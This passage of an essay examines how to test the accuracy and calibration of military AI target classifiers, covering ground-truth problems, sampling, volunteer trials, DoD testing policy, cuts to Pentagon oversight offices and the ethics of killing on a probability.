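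Deaths in strikes provide even worse labels, because US officials counted unidentified dead men as combatants by default. Official counts can also leave out whole campaigns. CBS News's *U.S. military operations killed 153 civilians last year, Pentagon says* (2026) notes that the 153 civilian deaths the Pentagon acknowledged for 2025 exclude anyone killed in the attacks on alleged drug boats. A tester who used that count as ground truth would find no errors at sea, even if those attacks had killed civilians. When nobody knows whether the dead were combatants, it is more honest to leave the case open and report a range, as with the "unknown" dead in Pakistan.

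Most nominated people are never attacked, and investigators rarely find out who they were. Checking only the strikes gives a misleading measure of the classifier's accuracy because commanders choose whom to strike. Suppose they strike 100 of 1,000 nominated people after looking for further evidence, and 90 of the 100 turn out to be couriers. Investigators then pick 100 of the remaining 900 at random and find that 60 are couriers. The best estimate of the classifier's accuracy is 0.1 × 90% + 0.9 × 60%, or 63%. The rate among the strikes is higher because it also reflects the commanders' additional work.

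Random selection is essential because investigators who pursue only the cases that interest them will repeat the bias they are trying to measure. Finding out who 100 strangers are would take time and informants, and might put some of the strangers at risk. Capturing suspects can also show who they are, as Coast Guard boardings do, because a living person can be questioned and his documents checked.

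### How many checks are enough

If testers properly check 300 random cases and find no errors, the true error rate is probably below 1%. If the error rate were 1%, the chance of finding no errors in 300 cases would be about 5% (0.99^300). As a rule of thumb, the highest plausible error rate after a test with no errors is 3 divided by the number of cases checked.

A claim of 95% certainty needs fewer checks, and 59 in a row without an error would support it. But a classifier that is right 97% of the time would pass that test only about one time in six, so a fair test needs more cases and must allow some errors.

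Imperfect checks weaken the result. If the checkers notice only one error in five because they are reading the same file as the original analysts, 300 clean checks are still consistent with an error rate of about 5%. The result also applies only to the population from which the testers drew the 300 cases. Making the same claim about each of ten districts would require 300 cases from each, and testers would need a new set whenever developers retrained the model. Anyone who had to investigate each case on the ground would find these numbers hard to reach during a war.

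### Tests that avoid the analysts' labels

Testers can avoid much of this problem by using people whose status they already know. They could ask 300 drivers, reporters and aid workers to volunteer, track their phones and vehicles for a month, remove the names, and mix the files with real surveillance files. They would run the trial on stored data, separate from any live target list. Neither the software nor the analysts would be given the list of volunteers, and every volunteer they marked as a fighter would be a definite error.

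Testing a classifier on volunteers measures its false positive rate without requiring agreement on who is a fighter, but it does not give the positive predictive value. Even if the classifier makes no mistakes on 300 volunteers, its false positive rate could still be close to 1%, which is high when real fighters are rare. Volunteers may also differ from the people under surveillance, if only because they know that someone is recording them.

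Staged trials can test for misassociation. Lewis and Ilachinski propose software that warns when the vehicle under observation may no longer be the one the crew started with. To test it, two drivers in identical white cars could pass under the same bridge while satellite trackers record which is which. They also recommend software that flags changes, such as extra vehicles near a building, between recent images and those used for the collateral damage estimate. A third recommendation is software that recognises protective symbols like the red cross, and they report that the Australian military has already run successful field experiments on this. Each of these functions can be tested against an unambiguous right answer.

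When testers rerun a file with one source removed, they also have to remove everything derived from that source. Suppose a file scores 94% and contains the same tip from three agencies' databases. Deleting any one of the three entries leaves the score at 94%, which makes the file look robust. Deleting all three might lower it to 30%. The army therefore needs to record where each entry came from, but secrecy rules often prevent that.

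Testers could also give a rival explanation to half of the reviewers, chosen at random. Their copy of the file would include a note that the man may be an aid worker and a request to list what they would expect to see if he were. The other half would receive the same file without the note or the request. If the group with the note clears more of the seeded civilians without clearing many more known fighters, the note helps. If it clears more of both, the note has only made reviewers more cautious. This design would also show whether appointing a sceptic, as Lieutenant General Said suggested after the Kabul strike, improves identifications or only slows them down.

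Analysts' own probabilities should be scored the same way as the software's, as in Mandel and Barnes's study of Canadian forecasts. Suppose two analysts each identify ten men and get eight right, but one puts every case at 95% and the other at 80%. Their Brier scores are 0.183 and 0.160, and since lower is better, the more cautious analyst does better. An analyst gets the best expected score by reporting exactly what he believes, so the method doesn't reward exaggerating or hedging. But ten cases are far too few to judge anyone, and an analyst who learns that 95% gets a strike approved has an incentive to exaggerate.

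None of these tests shows who died in a real strike. To find out, investigators have to talk to people on the ground. Azmat Khan visited bombed sites in Iraq and Syria and found misidentification far more often than the Pentagon had recorded in its files. To produce an error rate, investigators would need to sample strikes at random, including those that prompted no complaint, and decide who the dead were before seeing the military's label. Witnesses can be mistaken or partisan, so documents help. After the strike on the school in Minab, Human Rights Watch's *Iran* (2026) matched names on lists of the dead with ages and other details on body bags and caskets.

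### What US test policy requires

The law of war puts little pressure on any single commander to run such tests. In *Benchmarks for Reducing Civilian Harm in Armed Conflict*, Margulies notes that the law judges commanders on the information reasonably available to them. A commander who receives an identification from an intelligence agency cannot start a new research project on each person, so a mistake may have been preventable even though nobody in the field broke the law. Margulies therefore argues that the duty of "constant care" to spare civilians applies to states as well as individual attackers, and that it requires systematic efforts. He concedes that the duty is loose and leaves the form of those efforts to each state.

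In the United States, *DOD Manual 5000.101* (2024) sets out Department of Defense policy on operational testing of AI-enabled systems. As issued in December 2024, it requires testers to keep an independent set of test data that the developers never see, including both unfamiliar examples and ones similar to the training data. Programmes must report accuracy, recall (the share of real targets that a system finds) and positive predictive value, which the manual calls "precision". They must also have a plan for monitoring the system after deployment, and testers must be able to detect drift in the data promptly.

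These are sensible requirements, and an honest test under them would probably have exposed the Air Force program's failure on a new sensor. But the manual does not mention calibration. All three listed measures depend only on whether the final answers were right, so a system could satisfy them with meaningless confidence scores. Testers may add measures suited to the mission, so they could check calibration. Under the manual, they should also assess whether users can recognise unexpected behaviour by the system.

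The manual has two larger gaps. By its own terms, it does not apply to generative AI, which would exclude the language models that Palantir added to Maven. It also requires the independent test data to be "operationally representative" but does not explain how to establish a person's true status. This omission hardly matters when the target is a tank, but when it is a suspected courier, testers could follow every instruction and still use analysts' opinions as the correct answers.

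### The test office after the cuts

The Pentagon's Director of Operational Test and Evaluation runs the independent office that wrote the manual and oversees testing. In May 2025 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered the office to cut staff. GAO, Congress's audit agency, reported in *Weapon Systems Testing* (2026) that the office's authorised civilian posts fell from 89 to 30 within a month, then rose to 45 by January 2026. The office oversaw 265 programmes in fiscal year 2024 and 173 in 2025. GAO found that some of the remaining staff had more work than they could handle and lacked the expertise to oversee certain programmes.

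The shortage seems worst where new software tends to appear. Scanlon (2026), in *Pentagon's push to field weapons faster risks outrunning its own oversight*, reports that in February 2026 the office was overseeing 15 of roughly 110 active programmes on a fast-track route that skips some of the usual steps. Oliverio (2026), in *Pentagon AI oversight office struggles to keep pace with department's ambitions*, reports that a separate Pentagon office, which has overseen the responsible use of AI since 2022, had filled three of its ten authorised posts by the same month.

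Outsiders can also see less of what the testers find. *Pentagon scraps public weapons testing reports amid oversight concerns* (Terrill, 2026) describes how two Democratic members of Congress demanded an explanation in August 2026 after the test office removed all its public reports from its website. The Pentagon says that the cuts to the office will save money. A smaller staff can still test fewer systems well, and a classified test of a targeting model would never have appeared on the website. But the loss of staff makes it less likely that anyone outside a programme will ask for an additional measure such as calibration.

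### The civilian harm offices

The best source of ground truth inside the Pentagon should be the people who investigate civilian deaths. In August 2022 the department adopted its Civilian Harm Mitigation and Response plan, which placed specialists in the regional commands and set up a Civilian Protection Center of Excellence in 2023. *The U.S. Built a Blueprint to Avoid Civilian War Casualties* (Allam, 2026) reports that the plan called for real-time mapping of where civilians were and deeper analysis of risks before an attack. Such a map would counter the habit of recording threats but not clinics.

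Hegseth polled senior commanders in early 2025 about cutting the civilian protection programme, and none chose to abolish it, according to *Top Commanders Told Hegseth Not to Cut Civilian Protection Program, Poll Showed* (Rose and Allam, 2026). Nine picked the least severe of three options, cutting 65% of the staff and keeping the work going, and two refused all three. Central Command asked to keep its 16 specialists and warned in a memo that losing them would bring "an increased risk of target misidentification". The command was defending the programme on military grounds, as a way of hitting the right targets.

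The department still cut the Center from 40 staff in January 2025 to nine by the end of the year, according to an unreleased Pentagon report cited in *Hegseth's War Department Slashed Civilian Protection Staff, Brought in AI Assessments* (Turse, 2026). Officials told Turse that the remaining staff may not investigate major incidents such as the Minab strike. The Center also scrapped a database of civilian harm records and developed an AI assistant to speed up assessments.

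The loss of the database may be the most serious for calibration, because testers can compare scores with outcomes only if somebody keeps searchable records of the outcomes. The assistant could be useful if it helps a small staff read more testimony. But if it learns from past assessments, which often dismissed allegations because brief video showed no bodies, it may repeat those judgements faster.

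In July 2026 members of Congress warned that the cuts might be illegal (Rose, 2026, *Hegseth "defunded, impeded" efforts to protect civilians, lawmakers say*). By the end of August the Pentagon was considering a partial restoration after senior officers objected (Bowman and Fadel, 2026, *Pentagon explores partially restoring civilian protection program*). In September no American delegation attended a meeting at NATO headquarters of an international group on protecting civilians that the US had helped found (Allam and Rose, 2026, *US absent as western powers meet on wartime protections for civilians*).

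None of these offices had the power to withdraw a faulty targeting system. Hudson (2026), in *America's AI War Has No Civilian Stop Rule*, proposes that credible evidence of grave civilian harm should automatically suspend the relevant software in similar missions until an independent review is complete. He compares this to an "error budget", under which software companies stop releasing new features after too many failures. A bill in the House would extend the Pentagon's AI policy to systems that influence the choice of targets, but does not include such a rule.

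Calibration tests could give the army a reason to suspend a target classifier without waiting for a disaster. If a system's 95% scores are well calibrated, ten or more mistakes in 100 random checks of those scores would occur by chance only about 3% of the time, so the army could agree in advance to suspend the system at ten. This would work only if the army could carry out those 100 checks and the checkers could report mistakes.

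### Killing on a probability

Some people would object on principle that no degree of calibration makes it acceptable to kill a particular person because of a probability. If 95 of the 100 men in a camp are fighters, then a 95% probability that each man is a fighter is perfectly calibrated. But a commander who shoots one of them on that basis alone kills him for being in the camp, and if he shoots all 100, he knows beforehand that five civilians will die. Philosophers of law raise a similar problem about courts, which are reluctant to convict a defendant on statistics about a group without evidence of what he did himself. Unlike a defendant, a man targeted by a drone can't answer the accusation, because he doesn't know about it.

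The usual reply is that human judgement is probabilistic too. A soldier who fires at somebody raising a rifle is sometimes wrong, and "reasonable certainty" allows for error without stating how much. Refusing to attach a number would not prevent these mistakes and would make them harder to count. This is a good answer to anyone who thinks uncertainty alone makes killing wrong, since that principle would rule out almost all use of force in war.

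It is a weaker answer to the point about evidence. A man raising a rifle at a soldier is a threat because of what he is doing, while a man who loads sacks and makes long drives only resembles people who are threats. But this distinction is between two kinds of evidence and has little to do with whether a person or a machine weighs them. If it is sound, it is an equally strong objection to a signature strike that an experienced analyst recommends without software.

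Requiring human involvement is not enough either. Human Rights Watch holds that militaries should not base targeting decisions solely on automated recommendations, but an officer who approves a name after 20 seconds would arguably meet that condition. Hudson takes a stricter view, that a person who sees only the final recommendation and cannot inspect the data behind it is not exercising independent judgement.

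Someone could accept that war involves killing under uncertainty and still object to how the risk is distributed. In the invented set, four in five drivers, journalists and aid workers with a score of 95% were innocent, while almost everyone else with that score was a courier. A commander who relied on the average would impose most of the risk of mistaken death on people because of the work they do. He could learn this only if somebody had measured the errors for that group. An opponent of such strikes could use the same measurement to estimate how many of these people the practice was likely to kill.
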